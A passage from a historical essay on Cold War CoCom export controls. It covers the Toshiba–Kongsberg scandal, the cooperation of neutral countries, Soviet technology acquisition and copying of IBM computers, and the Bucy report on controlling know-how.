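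The machines probably helped the Soviets make good propellers faster and in greater numbers. The $25–30 billion estimate is much less convincing, because it attributes nearly all the cost of tracking quieter submarines to one sale. The United States would have had to spend a good part of that money anyway.

### Earlier sales by other Western firms

Toshiba Machine was not the first Western company to supply this kind of equipment. Its employees said they saw a machine made by the French company Forest Line cutting a "very twisted propeller" in Leningrad in 1983. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* quotes a manager at Forest Line's parent company who knew of no such sale but said that any irregular one must have dated from the 1970s. An American official replied that Soviet submarines had become silent "only after the Toshiba stuff went in". The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives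 Guilty in Export Case* reports that American authorities had contradicted one another on that point by the time of the Japanese trial in 1988.

The Norwegian police found a much longer record of sales. According to their report, summarized in the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*, 140 of Kongsberg's computerized milling devices reached the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1984. Most went first to companies in other European countries, which attached them to their own equipment and exported the combined machinery. The police also found signs that American companies might have broken the rules, and passed the information to Washington.

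Norway published the report while it was trying to fend off American sanctions, so it had a motive to spread the blame. The US State Department still accepted the findings and spoke of a "well-established pattern" involving several Western corporations. This pattern matters more for judging CoCom than the eight Japanese machines do, because companies in several member countries had supplied the Soviet Union for a decade and no member government had stopped them.

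### Light sentences and heavier penalties

Most of those involved escaped prosecution because too much time had passed. Japan's three-year statute of limitations had expired for the sale of the machines, so prosecutors could charge Toshiba Machine and two of its executives only over parts and software the company had supplied later. In 1988 a Tokyo court gave the executives suspended sentences and fined the company 2 million yen (about $15,700), less than a thousandth of the price of the first four machines. In Norway, the police were investigating eight people when a two-year limit ran out on 4 June 1987. They had charged only one, the sales manager of Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, with giving false information to the licensing authorities.

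The two governments could act more forcefully outside the courts. Chronologies in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) list the measures they took. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with 14 communist countries for a year, a ban that King's College London values at more than $100 million. Japan also stopped C. Itoh from exporting machine tools to those countries for three months. Norway closed the Kongsberg subsidiary and ended the parent company's trade with the Warsaw Pact. The chairman and the president of Toshiba Corporation resigned on 1 July 1987. In September the corporation announced that its own investigation had found no one at the parent company who knew of the sales.

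Japan also rewrote its law. From September 1987, MITI could restrict exports for the sake of international peace and security, which removed the doubt created by the 1969 ruling. The maximum prison sentence and the time limit for prosecution both rose from three years to five, and attempted violations became an offence. MITI increased its export control staff from 40 to 103, and a council of senior officials began to review the most sensitive applications every week. Almost 2,200 companies set up their own compliance programmes.

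Norway's government announced a law covering services and technology as well as goods, with a ten-year time limit and prison terms of up to five years. It also proposed adding four licensing officers to an office of six.

### The fury in Congress

The affair became public when Americans were already angry about Japan's trade surplus. According to Wrubel, ten members of the House smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg for two to five years, which might have cost Toshiba as much as $4 billion a year in sales.

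The Reagan administration opposed the ban. It argued in State Department papers that punishing allied companies would invite retaliation and make allied governments less willing to cooperate, just as they were improving their controls. American companies, including IBM, General Electric and Motorola, also lobbied against the ban because many of them depended on Toshiba's parts. Apple could get the printer for its desktop publishing system only from Toshiba.

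The dispute seemed to be dying down until August 1987, when the CIA told the White House it had strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba Corporation, the parent company, had itself been transferring microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The allegation weakened the argument that Congress should not punish a parent for the acts of its subsidiary. The Japanese government investigated and denied any wrongdoing by the company. Members of Congress, who had received the same briefing, used it to keep the sanctions alive.

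The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act, which Reagan signed in August 1988, was much milder than the Senate's original ban. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years. It also barred federal agencies from buying from those two companies or their parents, with some exceptions. Toshiba Corporation could still sell televisions and computers to American consumers.

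### Whether the scandal strengthened CoCom

CoCom had failed as a system of enforcement. It had received a detailed and accurate accusation, passed it to the accused country's government, and accepted a denial that came from the company. Yet the scandal produced reforms that years of quiet diplomacy had not. In January 1988 the members met at Versailles and agreed on an American plan to shorten the lists and police the remaining items more strictly. *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* (Lachica and Browning, 1988) reports that the plan required each member to raise its penalties, add inspectors and share intelligence about suspicious traders. In return, the United States offered its allies easier access to American technology. The changes could eventually have removed the need for 36,000 of the 104,000 export licences the United States had issued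 the year before.

Japan's reforms made it harder for other members to excuse their own lax controls. Toshiba's lawyer, David Houlihan, said that European governments used to argue against controls by saying that Japan would sell the goods anyway. Stricter Japanese enforcement gave the other members some of the assurance they needed before they would restrain their own firms.

Japanese companies changed their behaviour mainly because they feared the American reaction. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported in March 1988 that Japan's exports to the Soviet Union were down by about 20 percent. An official of a Japanese association for trade with the Soviet bloc said the United States accounted for about 38 percent of Japan's trade and the Soviet Union for 1.3 percent. The threat of losing the American market succeeded after appeals to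 common security had failed, at least with companies that had so much to lose there. Kongsberg, by contrast, sold almost nothing in the United States, though it hoped to supply missiles to the US Navy.

The reforms left some old weaknesses in place. CoCom still had no inspectors. In Japan, MITI still decided whether to consult the foreign ministry about a case, and it consulted the defence agency only a few times a month. The European Community planned to remove its internal trade barriers by the end of 1992, and the National Academies' *Elements of a New Response* warned that smugglers might then send goods through whichever member had the fewest resources for export control. More licensing officers would catch careless lies but might not have exposed the Toshiba sale, which came to light because an insider wrote a letter.

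American officials wondered in 1988 whether Japan's new attitude would last. Almost three years after the scandal, the study for the National Academies concluded that Tokyo was enforcing the controls far more rigorously than ever before. By then communist governments were falling in Eastern Europe, and CoCom's members had begun to question the need for the controls.

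## Neutral and non-member countries

CoCom's rules applied only to its members, and several countries with capable manufacturers stayed outside. Sweden and Switzerland, both neutral in the Second World War, could make many of the goods that members had stopped selling to the Soviet bloc.

A country outside CoCom could weaken the controls by selling its own version of a controlled product to the Eastern bloc, or by buying the product from a CoCom member and re-exporting it there. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) describes how Czechoslovak officials in the early 1950s tried to get embargoed goods through Swiss and Swedish firms. Sales by non-members also affected what CoCom would control, because European members did not want to restrict goods that the Soviets could buy elsewhere.

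### Import certificates outside CoCom

CoCom's import certificates dealt with resale, and neutral governments could issue them without joining CoCom. The CIA's *Switzerland* (1987), a secret study of Swiss export law, describes the Swiss version, the "Swiss Blue". The Swiss government certified that the goods were for use in Switzerland, and the buyer could then send them to the Soviet bloc only with a Swiss licence and the consent of the country of origin.

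The system protected only goods for which the exporting government had asked for a certificate. The United States asked consistently, but Britain, France and Italy did not. Without a Swiss Blue, the buyer needed only a Swiss export licence to re-export the goods, which officials granted routinely, or no licence if the item was not on the Swiss control list.

Swiss controls had other gaps. Swiss firms could sell the bloc their own machines containing controlled parts, however advanced, if those parts made up no more than 10 to 15 percent of the value. "Mailbox companies" registered in Switzerland traded in Western technology that never entered the country, and Swiss law rarely applied to them. From January 1986 Switzerland required proof that controlled goods in transit had a lawful destination, but customs officers assumed that anything bound for another European country was lawful. The CIA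 knew of only one attempted diversion under the new rule, and thought Swiss customs might have discovered it by accident.

### The bargains of 1951

American officials also wanted the neutrals to restrict exports of their own products. Sweden and Switzerland refused to join CoCom because they considered membership incompatible with neutrality, so Washington sought informal promises instead.

In October 1950 Sweden agreed to stop re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. To get further concessions, the United States limited and delayed its sales of strategic materials to Sweden. In June 1951 Dag Hammarskjöld, then a senior Swedish official and later the UN secretary-general, reached an unofficial agreement with the American ambassador, Walton Butterworth. Sweden gave general assurances that it would not re-export American strategic goods to the East and would, if possible,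 avoid selling Swedish strategic goods there. The ball-bearing maker SKF, which the Americans had pressed directly, limited this trade more than its competitors in CoCom countries did.

Switzerland traded little with the communist countries, but this trade helped it show that it treated both sides alike. It offered to limit its strategic exports to the "normal" level of 1949–50. Britain and France were satisfied, but the Americans blocked many Swiss purchases of essential goods until the Swiss invited a delegation to Bern.

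The chief American negotiator, Harold Linder, complained in early July 1951 that the Swiss proposal implied exports at twice the 1949–50 level and four times the 1947–48 level. The Swiss also wanted to settle without going through the rest of the main list. According to a U.S. State Department telegram, the Americans replied that they could not agree to a deal when they could examine only part of it.

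Later that month the two sides reached the Hotz–Linder agreement, an oral understanding that cut Swiss exports of many strategic goods to an "essential" level. These limits were not quite as strict as CoCom's own controls. SWI (2024), the international service of Swiss public broadcasting, cites the historian Sacha Zala, who says Switzerland avoided a formal treaty to preserve its neutrality on paper.

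The agreement had little effect on Swiss trade apart from machinery. Exports to the Soviet Union had been falling since 1949, and in 1952 Swiss firms did not even fill their quotas. The Swiss government ended the agreement in September 1954, after CoCom had shortened its lists, but continued to restrict exports. In 1987 the CIA reported that Switzerland still had annual limits dating from the 1951 understanding, adjusted for inflation. It regarded the limits as the main weakness of the Swiss system because they capped the value of exports and took no account of how advanced the goods were.

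Jensen-Eriksen draws on research on Sweden by Birgit Karlsson, who concludes that agreement was possible because the Americans cared more about the content of the policy and the Swedes more about its form. Mikael Nilsson is more critical, describing the result as Swedish consent to American hegemony in Western Europe.

### Austria and Finland

Austria and Finland had less freedom to cooperate. Soviet troops occupied part of Austria until 1955, and Finland shared a long border with the Soviet Union and owed it reparations until 1952. CoCom's members feared that goods would reach the Soviet bloc through both countries, but also that strict controls would damage their economies and push them towards Moscow. The members let the two countries buy what they needed for normal peacetime use, watched the shipments closely, and reported their strategic exports to CoCom.

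American screening committees in Vienna and Helsinki monitored American goods, with secret help from local officials. Austria lost much of its ability to monitor trade when it liberalized imports and exports in December 1955. Finland still traded with the Soviet Union under government quotas, and its central bank controlled the payments, so officials could stop resales without announcing an embargo. The Finns refused to stop selling their own tankers and copper to the Soviets, but this mattered less after CoCom removed many such goods from its lists in 1954 and 1958.

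Austria came under heavier pressure in the 1980s. In 1984 the United States warned the Austrians that they would be left with "pastries and 1950s machinery" unless they tightened their re-export controls. One American exporter, Frank Bazzare, sold microcircuits used in radar, cruise missiles and antisubmarine warfare to an Austrian firm, which resold them to East Germany, Poland and the Soviet Union. *Court Reduces Sentence for Violating Export Administration Act* (Zagaris, 1985) reports that a judge later cut Bazzare's prison sentence from five years to one.

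The Austrians eventually agreed. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* describes the system that a panel of experts found there a few years later. Austria required an export licence for goods that had arrived under an import certificate, and firms promised to respect the original supplier's conditions. Austria restricted exports of its own products only to prevent shortages or price fluctuations, so even after the changes it did not participate fully in the embargo.

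### The VAX computers of 1983

The best-known diversion through a neutral country involved VAX computers, powerful minicomputers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation in Massachusetts. The company apparently delivered them to South Africa, which was not a CoCom member. From there they went by sea to northern Europe, on their way to the Soviet Union.

West German customs officers detained part of the shipment in Hamburg on 9 November 1983. Werner (1983), in *U.S. Has Bonn Stop Soviet-Bound Computer*, reported that they acted at Washington's request. The following month, the US treasury secretary thanked the West German finance minister for the "prompt and decisive actions" of his staff (Regan (1983), in *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan*).

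More of the equipment had reached the Swedish port of Helsingborg. The Press' *Computer probe* (1983) reported that police and customs officers watched four crates there over a weekend, while South Africa and the United States began separate but coordinated investigations. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that the Swedes held the cargo an hour before it was due to leave. The Monitor called the equipment a complete missile guidance system, although the VAX was a commercial machine that laboratories and engineering firms used for many purposes.

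Sweden then had to decide whether it could send the equipment back to the United States. More than a month after the Hamburg seizure, the New York Times' *Sweden Bars Computers On Way to Soviet* (1983) reported that the Swedish government had stopped the shipment to the Soviet Union. The machines seized in West Germany went to the US Defense Department. Tech Monitor reports that the department traded them to the Air Force for an older IBM computer, which it used to track export licences.

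The case showed that a neutral government could help CoCom without belonging to it. It also showed the limits of controls that depend on the stated destination, since the first stop was thousands of miles from the Soviet Union. But smugglers did not need a neutral country. In 1981 the US government put Richard Mueller, a West German businessman, on a list of forbidden customers. According to Time, Mueller still bought two other VAX computers from Digital's West German subsidiary through a company he controlled, and those machines went missing.

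### Easier licences under section 5(k)

The Pentagon's Bucy task force proposed in 1976 that the United States sell neutral countries only the technology it would also sell to the Soviet Union. Under section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, as amended in 1985, Congress instead offered countries outside CoCom the same licensing treatment as members if they adopted comparable controls. Officials called this "Gold Card" status. Countries without it faced closer scrutiny, because Reagan had ordered the Defense Department in January 1985 to review sales of certain technologies to 15 non-communist destinations.

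CoCom set out five elements of an effective national system:

- reliable import certificates and delivery verifications
- control over re-exports of listed goods from CoCom countries
- control over the country's own exports of listed goods
- cooperation in checking buyers before a licence and goods after shipment
- cooperation in enforcement, including in free-trade zones

The third element required the most of neutral countries, because they had long been more willing to control other countries' goods than their own. The United States granted benefits in stages as countries made progress. The table, based on the National Academies' 1991 study, counts the eight benefits then in force.

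| Country | First benefit | Position in late 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | All eight |
| Sweden | July 1987 | Three |
| Finland | August 1987 | All eight |
| Singapore | October 1987 | Two |
| Austria | December 1987 | Four, with the rest expected by the end of the year |
| South Korea | None before late 1990 | Easier sales to its government and faster licensing due to begin |

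The benefits varied a good deal in value. One was a licence decision within 15 days, or 30 if officials needed more time. Another let firms re-export most controlled American goods to CoCom countries without US approval. Two of Sweden's three benefits were already outdated, as was one of Singapore's. The Swedes complained to the American government when they realized Switzerland and Finland had better terms.

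South Korea signed a memorandum with the United States in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989, and further benefits depended on how well the government carried it out. South Korea already banned direct trade with the countries CoCom targeted because it presumed that goods sent there would reach North Korea. Hong Kong and Taiwan do not appear among the recipients of 5(k) benefits, although the Commerce Department required import certificates for some exports to Hong Kong.

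CoCom's other members had agreed to share the work of approaching newly industrializing countries, but some disliked asking those countries to control re-exports. The members also had little to offer in return, because most of them rarely restricted sales of listed goods to non-communist countries. The United States therefore provided almost all of the reward for cooperating.

### Finland's submersibles

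The Americans combined this reward with threats. *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) describes how Finland obtained its Gold Card. In March 1984, when the Finnish armed forces tried to buy American night sights for anti-tank missiles, Richard Perle linked the sale to Finland's controls on re-exports. The Finnish ambassador complained that the deal was being held "hostage".

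A more serious dispute concerned Rauma-Repola, a Finnish industrial group. In 1983 the Soviet Union asked it about building two research submersibles that could dive to six kilometres. The company kept the CIA informed in about a dozen meetings and discussions. The Americans raised no objection, and had implied that the company's steel hulls would not withstand the pressure. In February 1986, when it seemed that the submersibles would work, the US government changed its position and warned that the Soviets could use them to cut communications cables and remove the equipment that tracked Soviet submarines.

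Rauma-Repola refused to break its contract. The American ambassador told President Mauno Koivisto that Washington had frozen export licence applications for goods bound for Finland. According to the company's chief executive, CIA officials also mentioned firms that had gone bankrupt after ignoring the agency's recommendations. Koivisto promised to prevent re-exports of embargoed Western technology but would not forbid the sale of Finnish technology.

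In 1987 the two sides compromised. Rauma-Repola could deliver both submersibles, but later than planned and with lower performance, and it would accept no further orders. The governments exchanged carefully worded letters instead of signing a treaty. The Confederation of Finnish Industries, a private association, would screen export applications and warn the American embassy of planned sales of CoCom-level technology, including Finnish products.

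Threats brought the Finnish government into negotiations it had tried to avoid, and the Gold Card gave it a reason to accept lasting controls. Both depended on Finland's need for American technology. The United States also had little to lose by freezing licences for a small country, so the threat was more credible than a threat to cut off aid to a NATO ally.

Finland cooperated partly out of fear of losing American technology, but many Finnish industrialists were also strongly anti-communist and wanted closer ties with the West. The Americans repeatedly told the Finns that no substantial diversion through Finland had occurred in the mid-1980s. Perle worried instead that allied firms and governments would resist stricter rules if the Soviets could simply buy from Finland. This was a real possibility in telecommunications, where the Finnish company Nokia was probably the leading Western supplier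 to the Soviet Union.

### The price of informal cooperation

The neutrals followed much of CoCom's policy but had no vote on it. Denmark, as a member, could join other small countries to block American proposals, while Sweden had to prove repeatedly that Washington could trust it. Polish buyers who failed to get ball bearings from Sweden bought them from NATO countries instead, and called the Swedes "more Catholic than the Pope". The neutrals weakened their position by bargaining separately, although Denmark and Norway passed the Swedes information about CoCom's internal discussions.

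Secrecy protected the appearance of neutrality but required some dishonesty. The Swedish government told companies to refuse sales of listed goods unless it had approved them, and to blame a lack of raw materials or production capacity. The Soviets were suspicious anyway. Harto Hakovirta, a scholar of European neutrality, judged in 1987 that Moscow had little faith in the Western neutrals' promises to stay out of a war. *The Armed Neutrality Paradox* (Nilsson and Wyss, 2016) finds a similar loss of independence in Swedish and Swiss defence, where imported military technology gave foreign governments influence over the armed forces.

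The neutrals kept some of the commercial advantages of staying outside CoCom. During the Korean War they supplied roughly half of the goods that non-communist countries sold to communist Europe, and they still supplied almost 40 percent at the end of the 1950s. Their controls were looser than CoCom's, and communist governments seemed to regard the neutrals as less dangerous trading partners.

Informality also left the law unclear. In the late 1980s a Finnish court convicted two businessmen of treason for selling Western computer equipment to the Soviet Union. In 1991 the Supreme Court overturned the convictions because Finland had never committed itself to CoCom's rules, and the men paid fines for breaking Finnish export regulations instead.

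## Whether the controls slowed the Soviet Union

CoCom's members, and the neutral countries that worked with them, gave up sales to keep Soviet military technology behind that of the West. The Soviet Union remained behind in computers and microelectronics until it dissolved, but it might have done so without the controls. Their effect is the difference between what the Soviet Union achieved under them and what it would have achieved if Western firms had been free to sell.

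Controls could deny a Soviet programme a technology, delay its arrival, or make the programme spend more money or skilled labour to get it on time. Evidence of smuggling shows only that denial failed, because a factory that waits three years for a smuggled machine and pays twice the list price has still lost time and money.

### The size of the gap

The Soviet Union started close to the leaders in computing. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman 1979) dates the country's first stored-program electronic computer, the MESM, to 1951, two years after the first British one. But by the mid-1960s the United States had an overwhelming lead over every other country.

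Estimates for later years vary widely. In *The Farewell Dossier*, Gus Weiss, an economist who worked on technology policy under Presidents Nixon and Reagan, puts the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at more than a decade in the early 1970s. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) reports that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk by more than half in ten years. A National Academies panel put the general Western advantage at five to ten years in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. Weiss also cites a much larger figure that Roald Sagdeev, a science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, gave after the Soviet Union collapsed.

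| Period | Field | Estimated Soviet lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1950 | First stored-program computer | 2 years behind Britain | Goodman |
| Early 1970s | Computers and microelectronics | More than 10 years | Weiss |
| Mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 years | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 1985 | Microelectronics | 4–6 years | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 1987 | Technology in general | 5–10 years | Los Angeles Times |
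| Sagdeev's account of 1994 | Computers and microelectronics | 15 years | Weiss |

These figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend. A laboratory can make a few advanced chips years before a factory can produce them reliably. Sagdeev's figure is still hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's, unless the Soviets quickly fell further behind in the late 1980s or had fewer productive chip plants than Washington believed. The Pentagon also had a reason to report a small gap, because it attributed the narrowing largely to Western equipment that the Soviets had acquired, which was an argument for stricter controls.

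### The Farewell documents

Until 1981 American officials had little direct evidence of how the Soviet Union collected technology. Then Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence called "Farewell", photographed about 4,000 documents and passed them to France. Vetrov was an engineer who evaluated the material collected by Directorate T, the KGB's scientific branch. President François Mitterrand told Reagan about him at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981.

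The documents named more than 200 officers of Line X, the directorate's operating arm, working from ten KGB stations in the West. They also described what the Soviets had obtained and what they still wanted. Allied governments expelled or exposed about 200 officers and sources, and Weiss says Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. Soviet investigators discovered Vetrov's spying after he stabbed a fellow officer to death in a Moscow park, and the government executed him in 1983.

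Two American papers then described the Soviet collection effort to the public. The CIA wrote the first in April 1982, and the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprinted it for members of Congress. The second, the Pentagon's 1985 paper, gave many more figures and described how the weapons ministries drew up lists of Western hardware and documents. The Military Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) approved the lists and divided them among the KGB, military intelligence, the trade ministry and other collectors.

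The effort was large. In the late 1970s the VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year for these purchases, a sum the Pentagon valued at $1.4 billion. Directorate T had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. Military intelligence had another 1,500 officers abroad, all with some duty to collect scientific material.

By the early 1980s the ministries were making more than 3,500 requests a year, and collectors met about a third of them each year, wholly or in part. Weiss gives a much higher success rate for Line X, two-thirds to three-quarters. The figures may be compatible, because unmet requests stayed on the list. If collectors met a third of the outstanding requests each year, they would have met about 56 percent of a given year's requests after two years and 70 percent after three. On that assumption, the Soviets usually got what they asked for but often waited years.

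### How far to trust the figures

Both papers had a political purpose. Bobby Inman, then the CIA's deputy director, sent the first to Senator Nunn, hoping it would help with forthcoming hearings (*Letter to Sam Nunn from B. R. Inman*, 1982). The 1985 paper named no author, but the CIA probably wrote it too, since Robert Gates, who ran the agency's analysis, told a recipient that its graphics and style might look familiar (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*).

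Officials took a similar view in private. A secret 1983 intelligence estimate, included in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, describes Western technology as a major factor in Soviet advances in microelectronics and computers. But officials were also more candid in secret papers about what nobody knew. In October 1981 the CIA called the resulting loss of Western security "difficult-to-measure, but identifiable".

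According to the 1985 paper, Soviet ministries reported that Western technology had saved them 1.4 billion rubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. They credited documents on the American F-18 fighter with saving about five years of work on aircraft radar. The Pentagon acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate such savings to make themselves look important, but it thought these particular estimates were conservative.

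Even if the savings were accurate, they would measure only what the Soviets gained when Western protection failed, so they are not an estimate of what the Soviets lost when it held. Many of the most valuable items were also military secrets, such as the F-18 documents, which no Western firm could have sold even without CoCom. By contrast, about 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents the Soviets collected each year were unclassified, and many came from libraries, conferences and public databases.

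The Pentagon tried to estimate the value of the controls directly. According to the Los Angeles Times, its studies found that the Soviet military would save between $500 million and $1 billion a year if it could obtain the technology the controls denied it. The United States would then have to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence to keep up. The second range is exactly 14.6 times the first at both ends, so the Pentagon seems to have applied a single multiplier to the Soviet savings, in which case its estimate of American spending is only as reliable as that multiplier.

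### What smuggling cost

Smuggling added to the price of Western equipment, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how much. According to the 1985 paper, the Soviets paid professional smugglers "lucrative, but not outrageous prices", and more when a job became riskier. Some smugglers also installed and serviced the equipment. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, the Soviets obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, some of them legally.

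In its 1982 paper, the CIA estimated that this machinery, used together, could meet all of the Soviet military's needs for high-quality chips but only half of the country's total needs. Because the armed forces had first claim on scarce equipment, any shortage the controls caused probably hurt civilian industry more than weapons production.

Silicon is a rare case in which Soviet access to the same product can be compared before and after controls. Until 1980 the Soviet Union could legally buy the refined silicon used to make chips, and it bought hundreds of tons. After Western governments restricted the sales, the Soviets still acquired silicon, but they had to smuggle it through intermediaries around the world.

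Illegal buyers also risked getting faulty goods. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States use Vetrov's list to supply the Soviets with products that would pass inspection but fail later. Weiss writes that altered chips got into Soviet military equipment, that flawed turbines went onto a gas pipeline, and that false plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

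William Safire, who had worked near Weiss in the Nixon White House, wrote in a column carried by the Taipei Times (2004) that the sabotage caused a huge explosion in Siberia. Weiss's earlier account mentions no explosion, although he had proposed the operation and was proud of its results. The explosion is disputed and is poor evidence for the effect of the controls. The evidence better supports the point that a buyer who depends on smugglers cannot easily check the goods with the manufacturer.

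### The ball-bearing grinders

The Soviet Union also got around the controls by buying equipment legally and putting it to military use. The Kama River truck plant contained more than $1.5 billion worth of American and West European equipment and technology, and by 1981 the Soviet army was using its trucks in Afghanistan. The Soviets also bought two huge floating drydocks for civilian use and gave them to the navy, which repaired aircraft carriers and missile submarines in them.

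The most controversial legal sale was of ball-bearing grinding machines, which Washington licensed the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont to sell in 1972. A missile steers itself with gyroscopes and accelerometers, which sense turning and acceleration. The quality of these instruments depends partly on very small, precise bearings. Soviet missiles became much more accurate during the 1970s, and critics of détente blamed the sale.

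The CIA's 1982 paper supports only a weaker version of this charge. It found that the grinders let the Soviets make precision bearings in large numbers sooner than they probably could have on their own. But several other countries sold similar but slower machines, and just a few machines of either kind would have met the missile designers' needs. The Soviets could probably also have made enough precise bearings on their own grinders by throwing away most of what they produced.

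A hypothetical example shows why this last option was practical. If a Soviet grinder spoiled nine bearings out of ten, each good bearing would cost about ten times as much to make. That would ruin a washing machine manufacturer, but a missile programme could afford it because it needs far fewer bearings and has a much larger budget. Refusing the American sale would have raised Soviet costs and might have caused some delay, but it would not have prevented the Soviet Union from building accurate missiles.

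### Soviet causes of the lag

The Soviet Union fell behind in computing partly because its government did not try very hard to keep up. Goodman writes that in the 1950s both superpowers saw computers mainly as machines for scientific and engineering calculations. American firms then discovered a huge market for data processing, such as payrolls and accounts. They already had salesmen who visited offices to sell cash registers and adding machines, and customers who told them what to improve. The Soviet Union had no comparable business-equipment industry.

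The Soviet armed forces could have demanded more computers but gave them fairly low priority. Combined production of their main digital machine, the M-20, and its transistorized successor reached perhaps 3,000 units in about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. Goodman concludes that the military could have had better transistorized machines before 1964 if it had pressed for them.

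The Soviet government also restricted its own engineers' access to foreign knowledge. It bought a British Elliott 802 computer in 1959, and its specialists read Western journals, but travel restrictions kept them from learning from Western engineers in person. Other political restrictions stopped the knowledge that did arrive from spreading inside the country. Soviet leaders were content to leave the gap with the West open for much of this period, so Western export controls can explain little of it.

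Thane Gustafson's *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (1981), written for RAND, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon, extends this argument to Soviet industry as a whole. Gustafson argued that what matters in the long run is whether a buyer can absorb a technology, spread it beyond a few showcase plants and improve on it. Soviet civilian industries did this badly, and a dozen years of reforms had not changed that. He judged that these internal obstacles "dwarf" the effects of the strictest embargo the West could devise.

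Gustafson made an exception for the military. Soviet weapons designers were already highly skilled and could learn a great deal from foreign technology, so he saw a clear case for controlling goods with a direct military use. The 1985 Pentagon paper argued for much broader controls, but its explanation of Soviet weakness matched Gustafson's. It attributed the weakness to poor incentives, rigid bureaucracies, excessive secrecy and isolation from the West, and predicted that the Soviets would depend on Western innovation for years even if they reformed.

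### Copying the IBM System/360

In the 1960s Soviet leaders decided that they needed large numbers of general-purpose computers and chose to copy an American design, IBM's System/360, a family of machines announced in 1964. The Soviet version was the ES series (from the Russian for "Unified System"), which Western writers usually called Ryad. Its designers planned seven models of different sizes that could all run the same programs.

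The Soviets mainly copied the architecture of IBM's computers, meaning the set of instructions a computer accepts and the way it arranges data. Machines with the same architecture can run the same programs, even if their circuits are different. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, the Soviets expected this to save time and money and to let them use the large stock of existing IBM software. They still had to make the chips, memories and disk drives themselves.

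*The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey by Goodman and a colleague, calls the result "effectively a reverse engineering" of the IBM system. The ES machines were backward by Western and Japanese standards, but the survey still describes them as important to the bloc's economy and technology. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) found that the ES machines made up essentially all of the Soviet and East European effort in general-purpose computers.

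The date of the decision is uncertain. The official history gives December 1969, when the Soviet Union and five East European countries signed an agreement to cooperate. But Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, says a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences leaked the decision about ten years before the article, which would be around 1964.

Whether copying held the Soviets back depends partly on when they chose the System/360. If they chose it in 1969, the design was already five years old. If they chose it in 1964, when it was the newest available, they then took most of a decade to produce it, which would suggest problems in Soviet factories and planning more than a poor choice of model. The CIA reported in the 1970s that the programme was at least three years behind schedule.

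Copying did have lasting drawbacks. The Soviets always started late, because they could not copy a computer until it existed. They also tied themselves to IBM's later decisions, because they needed its new programs and had to follow its next family of computers, the System/370. In the mid-1970s the VPK assigned the KGB to get technical documents on three System/370 models.

The Soviets closely copied Intel's 8080A processor and gave the copy a similar part number, KR580IK80A. The 1985 paper predicted that copying would soon become difficult, because anyone copying newer chips would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master the steps used to manufacture the chips.

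The Soviets were behind in computing before they started copying Western machines. Goodman found that in the early 1960s they were already building equivalents of selected Western machines, but more slowly than the West had built the originals, and that they made no major practical contributions of their own. He also credited them with considerable progress in the 1970s, when they took in foreign technology on a massive scale. Copying probably kept the Soviet bloc following the West, but it also gave the bloc a usable family of computers, which its earlier policy had failed to produce.

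CoCom's part in this was limited. Controls could not stop Soviet engineers from adopting an architecture that thousands of IBM customers used, but they could make it harder to obtain disk drives and chip-making machinery, where Soviet industry was weakest. Without the controls, the Soviets might have bought more computers and built fewer. That would have helped computer users, but Gustafson found that imports alone did not teach Soviet industry to innovate and sometimes had the opposite effect.

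### The Bucy report

An American debate about what to control centred on copying. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), written by J. Fred Bucy's task force and usually known as the Bucy report, argued for protecting know-how more than products. It maintained that taking a finished product apart rarely revealed how to make it. A country that learns to make computers, instead of just buying one, can produce thousands and then improve them, and nobody can take that knowledge back.

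The task force studied four industries: airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and solid-state electronics. It ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they worked in each. The most effective were those in which the seller actively taught the buyer, such as building a complete factory, granting a licence with extensive training, or forming a joint venture. Trade exhibits, sales literature and sales of products without detailed operating instructions were the least effective.

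Three kinds of exports deserved the strictest control:

- detailed instructions for design and manufacturing
- "keystone" equipment, meaning the special machine that completes a production line made up otherwise of ordinary ones
- products that came with advanced instruction in how to operate, apply or maintain them

The report also proposed judging a sale by how much of the West's lead it would give away, a measure it called lead time. If the Soviets would need one year to master a process by themselves, selling it to them now would shorten the West's lead by one year. If they would need six years, the sale would shorten it by six. The task force therefore accepted some sales where both sides were improving the same technology step by step, but wanted to withhold everything essential to a breakthrough that the Soviets had not made.

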